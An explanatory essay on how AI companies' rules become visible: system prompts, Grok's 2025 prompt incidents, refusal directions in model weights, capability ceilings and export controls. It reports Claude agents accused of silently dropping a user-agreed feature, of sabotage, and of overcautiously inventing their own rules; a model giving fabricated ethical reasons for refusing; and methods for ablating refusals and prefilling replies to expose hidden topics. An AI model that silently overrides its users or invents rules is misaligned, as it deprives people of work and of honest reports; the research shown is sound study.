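| Specific | Weak: three examples and no clear boundary | The text is hardly clearer, but notices help users learn where the boundary lies |
| Kept with a record of changes | No changes yet, and a wider scope could have gone unnoticed | Partly: the changelog records the change but doesn't preserve the old text |
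| Matched by practice | Outsiders had no practical way to check | Outsiders can count fallbacks and refusals, but can't rule out hidden limits |
| Notified when applied | No | Yes, though sometimes only in a log |
| Open to challenge | Only the policy as a whole, since users couldn't identify their own cases | Users can report a particular mistake, and Anthropic decides what to do about it |

Notices helped most with the last two checks. They helped less with the fourth, because a notice shows only that the system restricted that request. A user who sees no notice still has to trust that Fable's answer wasn't weakened, since a silently weakened answer would also come without a notice.

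## What does a system prompt reveal about the rules in force?

Anthropic listed changing the text that reaches the model as one method for weakening Fable's answers. Providers and deployers do something similar in nearly every conversation when they put a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt is the part of an AI system closest to a written rule, because staff who can't program can still read it and change it within minutes. In July 2025 OpenAI used this method to build study mode, a ChatGPT feature that guides pupils through homework without doing it for them. Willison reported that it runs on instructions OpenAI wrote with teachers.

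Companies usually keep these texts confidential. A few have published theirs, which lets outsiders compare the text with what the model does.

### Which instruction wins

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) summarises the December 2025 version. Root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, come first, and neither deployers nor users can override them. Next come system-level rules, which OpenAI can change through system messages, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last and are defaults that context can implicitly override. Untrusted text, such as a web page the model looks up, has no authority. Within a level, explicit instructions outrank implied ones, and later instructions outrank earlier ones.

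If the pharmacy chain writes "Never state a dose" in its system prompt, the assistant should refuse a parent who asks for one, however politely she insists. If the chain later adds "Read out the dose printed on the packet" further down, the assistant should follow the new line wherever the two conflict. If the assistant looks up a web page containing the words "ignore the pharmacy's rules", it should treat them as information, not as an order.

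This ranking of instructions is less secure than a password. The model receives them all as one long text, with markers between the parts, and only its training makes it favour the higher-ranking parts.

Usually nobody sees the whole prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar et al., 2025) explains that users see only their own messages, and that the provider may not know what a deployer is using the model for. Even developers who write their own system prompt may be adding to a hidden one. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 gave him the correct date through the API although he hadn't supplied it, so OpenAI had apparently put some text ahead of his. He wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

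Asking a model about its rules is not a reliable way to learn them. Neumann and colleagues cite a prompt that Microsoft's Azure cloud service suggested to deployers, which included an instruction to decline questions about the model's rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Outsiders have recovered many confidential prompts, but they can't be sure a recovered text is complete or current unless the company confirms it.

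### Grok's three incidents in 2025

Grok 3 is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users read its prompt, which xAI did not protect, and discovered a search instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction on 23 February. The Decoder (2025) quotes him saying that an employee "pushed the change because they thought it would help", and that xAI reversed it once users reported it. According to eWeek, he blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said that code reviewers had missed the change and Musk was never involved.

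Because the prompt was readable, users could quote the offending sentence, and xAI could hardly deny it. Without the text, users would have had to notice that certain sources were missing from Grok's answers and then rule out an ordinary search failure.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's account on X, according to the xAI statement reproduced by Neowin. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that some of Grok's replies attributed this to an instruction from its creators. Users noticed the behaviour the same day, before they knew about the prompt change, because the replies were public and obviously out of place. A subtler change, such as a slightly colder tone towards one political party, might have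 gone unnoticed for months.

xAI said that whoever made the change had got round its review process, but it didn't name anyone. It promised stricter checks on changes and a team to watch for incidents around the clock. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

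The published files couldn't show what had happened on 14 May. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mainly technical instructions in them and no evidence of the change. That isn't surprising, since xAI had already repaired the prompt by then, but the public still had to rely on xAI's description of the change. The files didn't clear up the next controversy either. The Decoder (2025) reported that when Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, xAI did not say whether the same change was responsible.

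On 8 July Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic tropes and calling itself "MechaHitler". Again people noticed the problem from the replies. This time outsiders could examine a published prompt, but at least one careful reader blamed the wrong lines. Two days after the posts began, Willison guessed that the cause was an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, together with one to assume that the media are biased.

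xAI then blamed three other lines. It had identified them by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops. One told Grok, "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and to reinforce hateful posts already in the thread.

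Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the prompts on GitHub. xAI's staff were evidently copying prompts there by hand, and he recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Without automatic publication, readers can't tell whether the public record is complete.

The prompt may not have been the only cause, either. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that changing a few lines could make other companies' models behave this way. If he is right, Grok's training had left it unusually susceptible to such instructions, and deleting the three lines removed the trigger without correcting that susceptibility.

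Publishing worked better for a problem that came up the same week. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's views before answering. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning that an AI has no opinions and that, since xAI had made it, it should look up what xAI or Musk had said. In effect, Grok was following an unwritten rule. xAI responded by adding an instruction to base its answers on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It posted the change on GitHub, where Willison could read the new line and see that xAI later added to a related one.

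### Which companies publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing such prompts before xAI, which Neowin described as the first leading AI company to do so. Anthropic released the Claude 3 prompt as a one-off in March 2024 and has published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since that August. The table shows what each company published in 2026.

| Company | What it publishes | What is missing | Record of changes |
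|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps | Prompts for Claude Code and Cowork, and the descriptions of tools the model can use | Dated versions for each model |
| xAI | Prompts for several Grok products, including text it puts ahead of API customers' own prompts | As of July, anything newer than December 2025 | GitHub's history, as far as xAI updates it |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec, but not the prompts of its deployed models | ChatGPT's system prompt | Dated versions of the Model Spec only |
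| Google | Neither the prompts nor a detailed specification of behaviour | Gemini's system prompt | None |

The entries rest mainly on the Future of Life Institute's comparison of July 2026. The institute says xAI releases its prompts regularly, but dates the last update to December 2025. By the end of May 2026, Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, whose scores the institute reproduces, included a newer model, Grok 4.3. Anyone who relied on xAI's repository that summer may have been reading instructions for a product the company had since replaced. In April, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. He may have overlooked xAI's files or no longer counted them.

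Anthropic's record is the most useful of the four, though it has gaps. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the updates don't apply to the API, where customers write their own prompts. As Willison (2026) noted in September, the record also leaves out Claude Code and Cowork, the products where Claude does work on a user's behalf. The missing tool descriptions matter too, because they can contain instructions about when to search or what to do with a file.

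Because the versions have dates, readers can follow small policy changes. On 19 November 2025, for example, Anthropic added a passage to two models' prompts that lets Claude insist on "kindness and dignity" from someone who insults it.

A prompt can also reveal a rule enforced at another layer. In one published prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that the user may have selected Fable and that a safeguard may have redirected the question to Opus 5. Anthropic included this so that Claude can help a user confused by the switch. An outsider can learn from the passage which model takes over, but classifiers decide which questions trigger the switch.

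OpenAI's coding tool Codex is a partial exception to the company's practice, since some of its instructions are public. One instruction for GPT-5.5 begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and allows exceptions only where such creatures are clearly relevant. The rule is easy to understand, but almost nobody could guess from its wording why OpenAI needed it. Presumably the model had been mentioning goblins too often.

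### Does the text predict the behaviour?

Governments have started to treat system prompts as evidence, in American procurement rules and the EU's code of practice. This makes sense only if the text is a fair guide to what the model will do. *Prompt Governance?*, a literature review by Neumann and colleagues, shows that researchers agree little on whether it is.

They searched for papers from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, they screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. From each of these, they took explicit claims about what system-level instructions are for or what they achieve, and noted whether the instructions were said to help or hinder the goal.

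The claims fell into eight categories. Six concern the AI system: aligning it with people's values, making it accessible to control, adapting it to different uses, improving its performance, keeping it stable and keeping it secure. The other two are about writing and maintaining the prompt, and auditing it.

The findings on stability are the most relevant to whether a published rule is a reliable guide. Some papers report that explicit priorities and layered instructions keep a model's behaviour consistent, even in long conversations or on unfamiliar subjects. Others report that models resolve conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, break explicit constraints and drift as a conversation goes on. Reordering the instructions or adding more can change the result. In some tests, models followed instructions with lower authority more reliably than those with higher authority.

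These contradictions don't prove that prompts are useless, because the review collects claims from studies of different models and tasks without combining their results into one estimate. It also doesn't trace how the claims changed over time, so a failure in a 2023 model counts alongside a success in a 2025 one. Newer models may well follow their prompts better. But an overseer can't assume that an instruction like "Never state a dose" works in a particular product just because it worked in a study.

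A prompt can also have effects that its author didn't intend. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where a model learns who it is talking to. The six models they used were a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They took 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian", and put one of them either in the system prompt ("You are talking to…") or in the user's message ("I am…"). They then asked the model to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and used a program to score how negative each text was.

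Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the negativity of the text about group *j* when the model believes it is writing for audience *i*. For each group, the researchers calculated

*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ.

If scores for the texts about centrists range from 0.1 for one audience to 0.7 for another, the value for centrists is the difference, 0.6. The researchers averaged these values over all the groups for each position, then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

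The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically zero for GPT-4o mini, at −0.003. Each company's larger model showed a bigger difference than its smaller one. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who help maintain an unequal status quo. It described them neutrally, as people who take ideas from both left and right, when the user said she was a socialist herself.

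In another test, the models ranked four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ, in each of 40 scenarios. With "Black" in the system prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked one set of patients A, C, B, D and wrote in an imitation of Black American speech. With the same word in the user's message, it ranked them A, B, C, D and wrote in ordinary prose. Swapping two patients like this could matter a great deal to someone waiting for an organ. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here five of the six pairs agree, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings would have a tau of 1.

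One weakness of the experiment is that the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. The wording therefore changed along with the position, and the extra sentence may explain some of the difference. Much more capable models have also since replaced the ones tested. The result is still a useful warning about reading prompts, because an auditor could easily approve that sentence as harmless personalisation and learn only from the answers that it had affected how the model described other people.

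### Using a disclosed prompt

For an overseer, a disclosed prompt is mainly evidence of intent. It can show that somebody at the company chose a rule, such as the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which is valuable when the company would otherwise call the behaviour a bug. A prompt that doesn't mention a subject proves much less, because a rule about it may come from training, a classifier or a part of the prompt the company left out.

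Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, warn that regulators who judge a system prompt by its wording may certify only good intentions, because a provider could show them a well-written prompt while relying on training to produce different behaviour. They want companies to document each version, the reason for each change, where the prompt was used and who approved it. They also want behavioural tests, repeated after every update, that check for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

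Dated versions of the system prompt would let an overseer match a strange answer to the prompt in force at the time. For the change at 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, the record would have had to update automatically, because a file that staff upload the next day contains only what they choose to include. The company could also store a version number with every answer. The overseer would still need some assurance that the number was correct, but the company would find a false record harder to explain away than a missing one.

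Outsiders can test how much a sentence in a published prompt changes the model's answers by supplying the prompt through the API with and without that sentence, much as xAI did when it looked for the cause of the July posts. Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant refuses 190 of 200 dose questions with "Never state a dose" in the prompt, and 120 without it. The sentence then accounts for about 70 refusals, and the other 120 probably come from the model's training or a filter. Even with the sentence in place, ten parents still get a dose that the written rule forbids. The overseer would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model, even if the prompt stayed the same, because the same sentence may have a different effect with new weights.

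## Can a rule be read from a model's weights?

Without "Never state a dose" in its prompt, the pharmacy chain's assistant still refused 120 of 200 questions. Suppose the chain switches to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and gets similar refusals. Its engineers can open the file and look for the rule. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. An engineer reading one weight per second would need almost 90,000 years to read them all. She still wouldn't find the rule, because no single weight stands for medicine or for refusing, and many of the same weights help produce answers about unrelated subjects.

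How much outsiders can find out about a trained limit depends partly on how the engineers put it in.

### Three ways to train a limit

The engineers can leave material out of the training data. A model trained without any table of children's doses should be bad at giving them, but it won't necessarily refuse to try. It may guess, or work out a dose from what it has learned about adult doses and body weight. The company also has to find the unwanted material among an enormous number of documents, and the model can learn from anything the search misses.

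They can instead train the model to decline dose questions or to answer them less well. Refusal training can leave the model's knowledge largely intact. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) shows how little may stand between that knowledge and the user. The researchers compared a model's internal numbers on harmful and harmless requests and obtained a direction, *r*, in much the same way as engineers obtain a steering vector. If *r* has length 1 and *h* is the model's list of numbers at some step, then

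*h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*

is the same list without the part that points towards refusal, and a model altered in this way mostly stops refusing.

Adding *r* has the opposite effect. When the researchers asked a model with *r* added to explain a machine-learning algorithm in one sentence, it refused, with the stated reason that the explanation "would be unethical and potentially harmful". Its refusal to write an essay in favour of a lower voting age had the same stated reason. Adding *r* caused both refusals, so the ethical objection was made up. A parent who asks a chatbot why it won't state a dose may also get a made-up reason.

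Finding this direction comes closer than anything else described here to reading a rule from the weights. An engineer who knows the direction can predict a refusal before the model produces a word. She still doesn't know which subjects the model refuses or whether anyone intended it to refuse them.

The engineers can also write down general principles and train the model to follow them. Anthropic calls its written principles a constitution, the same word it uses for the rules behind its classifiers. In a method the company introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it. The engineers then train a model on the rewritten answers. A model also picks the better of two answers according to the principles, and its choices serve as rewards in further training.

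People can read and debate such principles, but one like "avoid advice that could injure someone" doesn't mention doses. The model might decline to tell the parent how much paracetamol to give, or it might tell her because the child could also be harmed if she guesses. The people who wrote the principle may never have considered the question.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro before and after

Moonshot's newest model provides a rare measurement of the effect of leaving material out of training. On 24 October 2026 the company said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed cyberattack material from the training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The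 previous model had scored 33 per cent.

The removal reversed 9.5 points of the 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The same change doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it would probably matter little to a criminal who can try again after a failure. The rest of the gain presumably came from training that wasn't specifically about hacking. Maier describes a large increase in reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, across hundreds of subjects. A model that gets better at finding mistakes in ordinary code also gets better at finding the mistakes that attackers exploit.

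Anthropic seems to have expected this problem. It intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but it also checks the model's internal signals on every request and sends exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8. Moonshot can run similar checks on its own service, but it can't impose them on people who download the weights and run the model themselves. For those users, the limit has to be in the weights. Leaving material out then makes more sense than training refusals, because a downloader with modest skills might remove refusals with the subtraction above but would need suitable material and more training to restore missing knowledge.

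Maier praises the launch post for its frank account of the cut but notes that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the weights came out, which Moonshot promised by 4 November. With the weights, outsiders can check the 81 and the 33 by running the hacking test on the new model and its open-weight predecessor. To check the 90.5, they would need the version trained with the cyberattack material, which Moonshot has good reason not to release, so they have to trust Moonshot about how much difference the limit made.

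### A ceiling on Claude Fable 5.2

In Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, launched on 9 November, Anthropic used training to hold back some of the abilities it had tried to restrict silently in June. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports from the launch document that Anthropic limited progress in the research skills that could speed up AI development most directly. Both models are roughly as good as Claude Opus 5.5 at improving the architecture of language models and at optimising kernels (the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips).

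The document exempts traditional machine-learning research, coding by agents, and interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Anthropic also promises that it doesn't alter these abilities while the model is running. For a few subjects, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, the system visibly switches to Opus 5.

According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5.5 is as good at AI research as Mythos 5.1, the previous model in the stronger series, or slightly better. Fable 5.2 should therefore be about as useful for this work as the model it replaced, and better at other things.

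This limit also applies to people whom a filter would let through. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, like their June predecessors, so passing an identity check doesn't remove a limit in the weights. Anthropic could still train another model without the limit for its own staff.

Anthropic published the limit at launch, in the document most people would read, which is a clear improvement on June. But "about as good as Opus 5.5" describes a result and doesn't show whether the limit affected a particular answer. A limit on skill doesn't sort requests into blocked and allowed, as a filter does, so an engineer who gets a mediocre kernel can't tell whether the cause was the limit, an ordinary mistake or the difficulty of the job.

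Outsiders can test the ceiling across many tasks if they choose hard ones. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 isn't appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. On easy tasks, then, the two would tie in every subject. Suppose that on hard tasks Fable solves 70 per cent of the coding problems and Opus solves 50 per cent, while both solve 50 per cent of the kernel problems. That pattern would fit Anthropic's description. If the two also tied in interpretability, the limit might cover more subjects than announced, or Fable might not have improved there.

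### Accusations of sabotage

Two weeks after the launch, users began to accuse Claude of deliberately ruining their work. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor according to his LinkedIn profile, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had built a tool that sent such work to other companies' models. A developer called Astropulse then compared a model trained for 24,000 steps with Claude against one trained for only 4,000 with Google's Gemini Neon. He said that Gemini had also reviewed his other projects and found "active decisions" to slow his tools down.

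Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied on X on 27 November that Claude had not been trained to sabotage anything and that old screenshots of the Fable 5 system card were contributing to the rumour. He acknowledged the ceiling on Fable 5.2, but said many of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. According to KIberblick, he also said that Opus 5.5 does the same without the changes made to Fable's training.

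The evidence for sabotage is thin. Astropulse's comparison used two training runs and a competitor's model as the judge, and some programmers on Hacker News thought that Claude and OpenAI's Codex made equally clumsy choices once a project went beyond well-documented work. Nobody has published a controlled test. Arbus's explanation isn't proven either, and KIberblick points out that even Anthropic can't rule out that the ceiling affects work users consider ordinary machine learning. Users might have been more willing to believe Arbus if Anthropic had not hidden a safeguard five months earlier.

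An overcautious model could enforce a rule its maker never chose. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating platform Keeper, accused Claude of silently adding rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and of sabotaging an estimate of users' IQ. As Pearl reads his posts, the agent appeared to agree to a racial criterion, then removed it without saying so. Although many people would object to the feature itself, Keeper's staff needed to know that the agent had dropped it, and the agent could have told them by openly refusing.

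Arbus suggests asking Claude to list the rules it has made for itself and delete the unnecessary ones. This is worth trying because an agent on a long task may have written such a rule into its notes, where a user can find it. A list the model composes afterwards is weaker evidence because the model may invent rules, as it invented an objection to explaining an algorithm.

### Published principles and measured behaviour

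When a company publishes its principles, outsiders can use them to judge whether a behaviour is a failure. If the principles favour privacy and the model helps a man track his former wife, nobody has to argue about what the company wanted. But the principles are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. OpenAI concedes that training can fall short of its Model Spec, and Anthropic's own tests show that behaviour changes from one Claude model to the next.

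Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 and found their safety broadly comparable. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. In single exchanges, it gave slightly fewer harmless responses, mainly when people asked about illegal substances. A careful reader of the constitution could not have predicted where the newer model would do better or worse.

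When Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the safeguards of the finished product, it helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic presumably wanted only the first change, and the two results together suggest why training can miss its target. Training may have made the model more willing to help with security work in general, instead of teaching it to better distinguish defenders from attackers.

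Measuring the gap is also harder for a principle than for a prohibition. An overseer can turn "never state a dose" into 200 questions and count the answers that contain a dose. Suppose instead that the principle is "weigh the benefit of information against its risks", and the model answers 80 of the 200 questions and declines 120. A fair judge might find all 200 responses defensible. The model would then score as fully compliant, even though a parent's chance of getting a dose depended on how she phrased the question. An overseer should therefore measure consistency as well as compliance, for instance by asking each question in ten wordings and recording how often the decision changes.

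### Political refusals that nobody announced

Moonshot and Anthropic announced their limits and could expect some credit for them, but a company that trains a model to avoid criticising a government has less to gain from disclosing it. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for refusals of this kind without starting from a list of suspected topics, because a fixed set of questions can reveal only the refusals that its writers thought to test for.

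The program uses prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. If the reply begins "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)", the model tends to continue the list. The program starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic", keeps up to ten subjects from each reply and discards near-duplicates. Because the prefilled words can influence which subjects the model lists, the program checks each new subject separately. It has the model write six requests about the subject and tests whether the model will answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program records the subject as forbidden and uses it to search for more.

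The researchers first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, an open model trained to refuse 36 kinds of request. Its makers had published their safety training data, so outsiders could, unusually, check the results against a known list. Within 1,000 prompts the program found 31 of the 36 according to the paper's summary, or 30 according to its detailed breakdown. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28. Both methods did well on subjects such as fraud but missed several kinds that concern the style of a request, such as a user sharing a dream. The researchers had also tried asking "What do you think of…?" about each subject, and found that this missed refusals triggered by how people ask rather than what they ask about.

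They then tested DeepSeek-R1-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The program revealed political refusals that simply asking the model did not. The model refused requests about Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, the Chinese political system, the Covid pandemic and censorship, among other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Llama, the reference model, answered requests on these subjects, which is good evidence that the refusals came from DeepSeek's retraining and not from Meta. The two models differed much less on illegal activities. The dose rule would also have varied between models, since Llama and DeepSeek's version both refused requests for medical advice, while Claude Haiku 3.5 gave it.

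DeepSeek's model still knew about the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square. It normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it described the protests when the researchers began that reasoning with "I know that". In ordinary use it often left the reasoning empty and went straight to an apology. In a set of 300 responses, the reasoning was empty in about 144 of the 150 refusals (96 per cent). But it was also empty in roughly 96 of the other responses, including short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official position. Empty reasoning therefore suggests a refusal but doesn't reliably identify one. It also doesn't seem to be the main cause of the refusals, because the model refused only three of 100 harmless questions when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning.

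The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's model to remove its censorship and tested the result with a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues found that the full version answered freely, but a compressed version refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics. The compressed version rounded each weight from 16 bits to 8 to save memory, which people expect to leave behaviour almost unchanged. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that paying customers were getting this version, and the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The censorship came back even though Perplexity had tried to remove it, and only a test of the model customers were actually using could have caught it.

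The method has limits. It detects only refusals, so it counts a fluent repetition of the official line as an answer. It needs prefilling, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer through their APIs at the time. It also can't distinguish a deliberate rule from an accident of training. Rager and colleagues say outsiders would need the training data to do that. In DeepSeek's case the pattern looks deliberate, because it follows one party's sensitivities so closely. Even then, nobody can tell from the weights whether an official ordered it, the company anticipated such an order, or the model learned it from the writings of people under censorship. Later work, such as *Refusal Steering* (2025), aims at fine-grained control of refusals on sensitive topics, which would help people add refusals as well as remove them.

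### Who answers for an open model?

Open weights made most of this testing possible. A researcher who has downloaded a model doesn't need an account and can't lose access for asking awkward questions. She can inspect the model's internal numbers and repeat an old experiment years later on the same weights, which nobody can do with the hidden version of Fable's safeguard. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, used a similar argument against restricting the release of weights at that time. It said a ban would limit what researchers and regulators could learn about the technology. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and left open the possibility of later restrictions.

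The same freedom makes it harder to decide who should answer for a model's behaviour. When Perplexity's service refused a question about Tiananmen Square, three companies in two countries had worked on the model behind it. Meta had trained the original, DeepSeek had probably added the refusal, and Perplexity had failed to remove it completely before compressing the model. This is Bovens's problem of many hands. Perplexity was still the obvious company to complain to, because it ran the service and could fix it. If a student downloads the compressed version from a stranger and runs it on her own computer, she has nobody to complain to.

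Moonshot faces the same difficulty. A regulator can reasonably ask the company why it considered a score of 81 per cent low enough for release. But if someone retrains Kimi on cyberattack material and shares the result, Moonshot can't withdraw the copies or even count them, and it would be odd to hold it solely responsible for a change it had tried to prevent. Each company can answer for what it released or for the service it runs, but someone who uses a model privately may answer to no one until after they have caused harm.

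To work out who changed what, an overseer needs to know whether a copy of a model is the original. The maker can publish a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. If a copy's code matches, the copy is the maker's own version. A mismatch shows only that something has changed, and many harmless copies would fail to match because compression also changes the code.

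## How are chips, computing power and models controlled without a public rule?

Anyone can download Kimi, but running a model that large for many customers takes a lot of advanced chips, and the United States controls where companies may send them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It publishes most of its rules, but it can also tell a single company in a private letter that it now needs a licence. The company's competitors and customers may never see the letter.

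### What BIS publishes

In October 2022, BIS published its first broad rule on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have generally needed a licence for export to China, and some less powerful chips need one too.

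A supplier can check a chip's data sheet against the threshold before signing a contract. A manufacturer can also design a chip to stay under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20, which it made for the Chinese market with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400.

Chinese companies could also get round the limits by renting chips in a third country instead of importing them. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

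"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. A data centre in Japan could therefore rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. If the operator rented out another 500 at a second site and ran both sites as one network, the total would be about 15.8 million TPP and the rule would apply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau thinks buyers are more likely to pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from the licence requirement.

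Outsiders can read the threshold, and they have until 19 January 2027 to send the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) comments arguing that it is too high or too low. But the rule was already in force when the comment period opened, and data centres that already serve such customers have only 90 days to get a licence. Unusually, the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so Congress knows whom to question.

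A published export rule may not be enforced. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. Four months later, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove it until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not tell whether BIS still enforced a November 2023 license requirement for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

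### Licences decided one at a time

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider some sales of advanced chips to China case by case, and published the conditions. Applicants must list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer must screen its customers, and an outside laboratory must check the capabilities of the chips in every shipment before it leaves the United States.

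Some licence conditions extend to the models that customers train on the chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, if the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer those models' weights to users the licence doesn't name, unless BIS authorises it.

BIS doesn't publish the licences, and US law keeps most information about applications confidential, partly to protect trade secrets. So an outsider can read the general conditions but can't see which companies met them, what further terms BIS added, or whether it treated two similar applicants alike.

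### Nvidia's letters

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a written notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government keeps the letters private, but they often come before a broader public rule.

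On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The public learned of this five days later because Nvidia, as a listed company, disclosed it in a securities filing. Nvidia warned that about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter were at risk. The government issued a broad public rule in October.

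In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia again disclosed this in a filing, and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the published performance threshold. The case shows why officials like letters, which can close such a gap in days, while a new public rule may take months. But anyone who read only the published thresholds would have thought Nvidia could still sell the chip freely.

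Both disclosures depended on the sums involved. A listed company has to warn investors about a loss that matters to them, but export rules didn't require Nvidia to tell the public anything. If BIS had sent the same letter to a small private supplier, the public might never have heard of it.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

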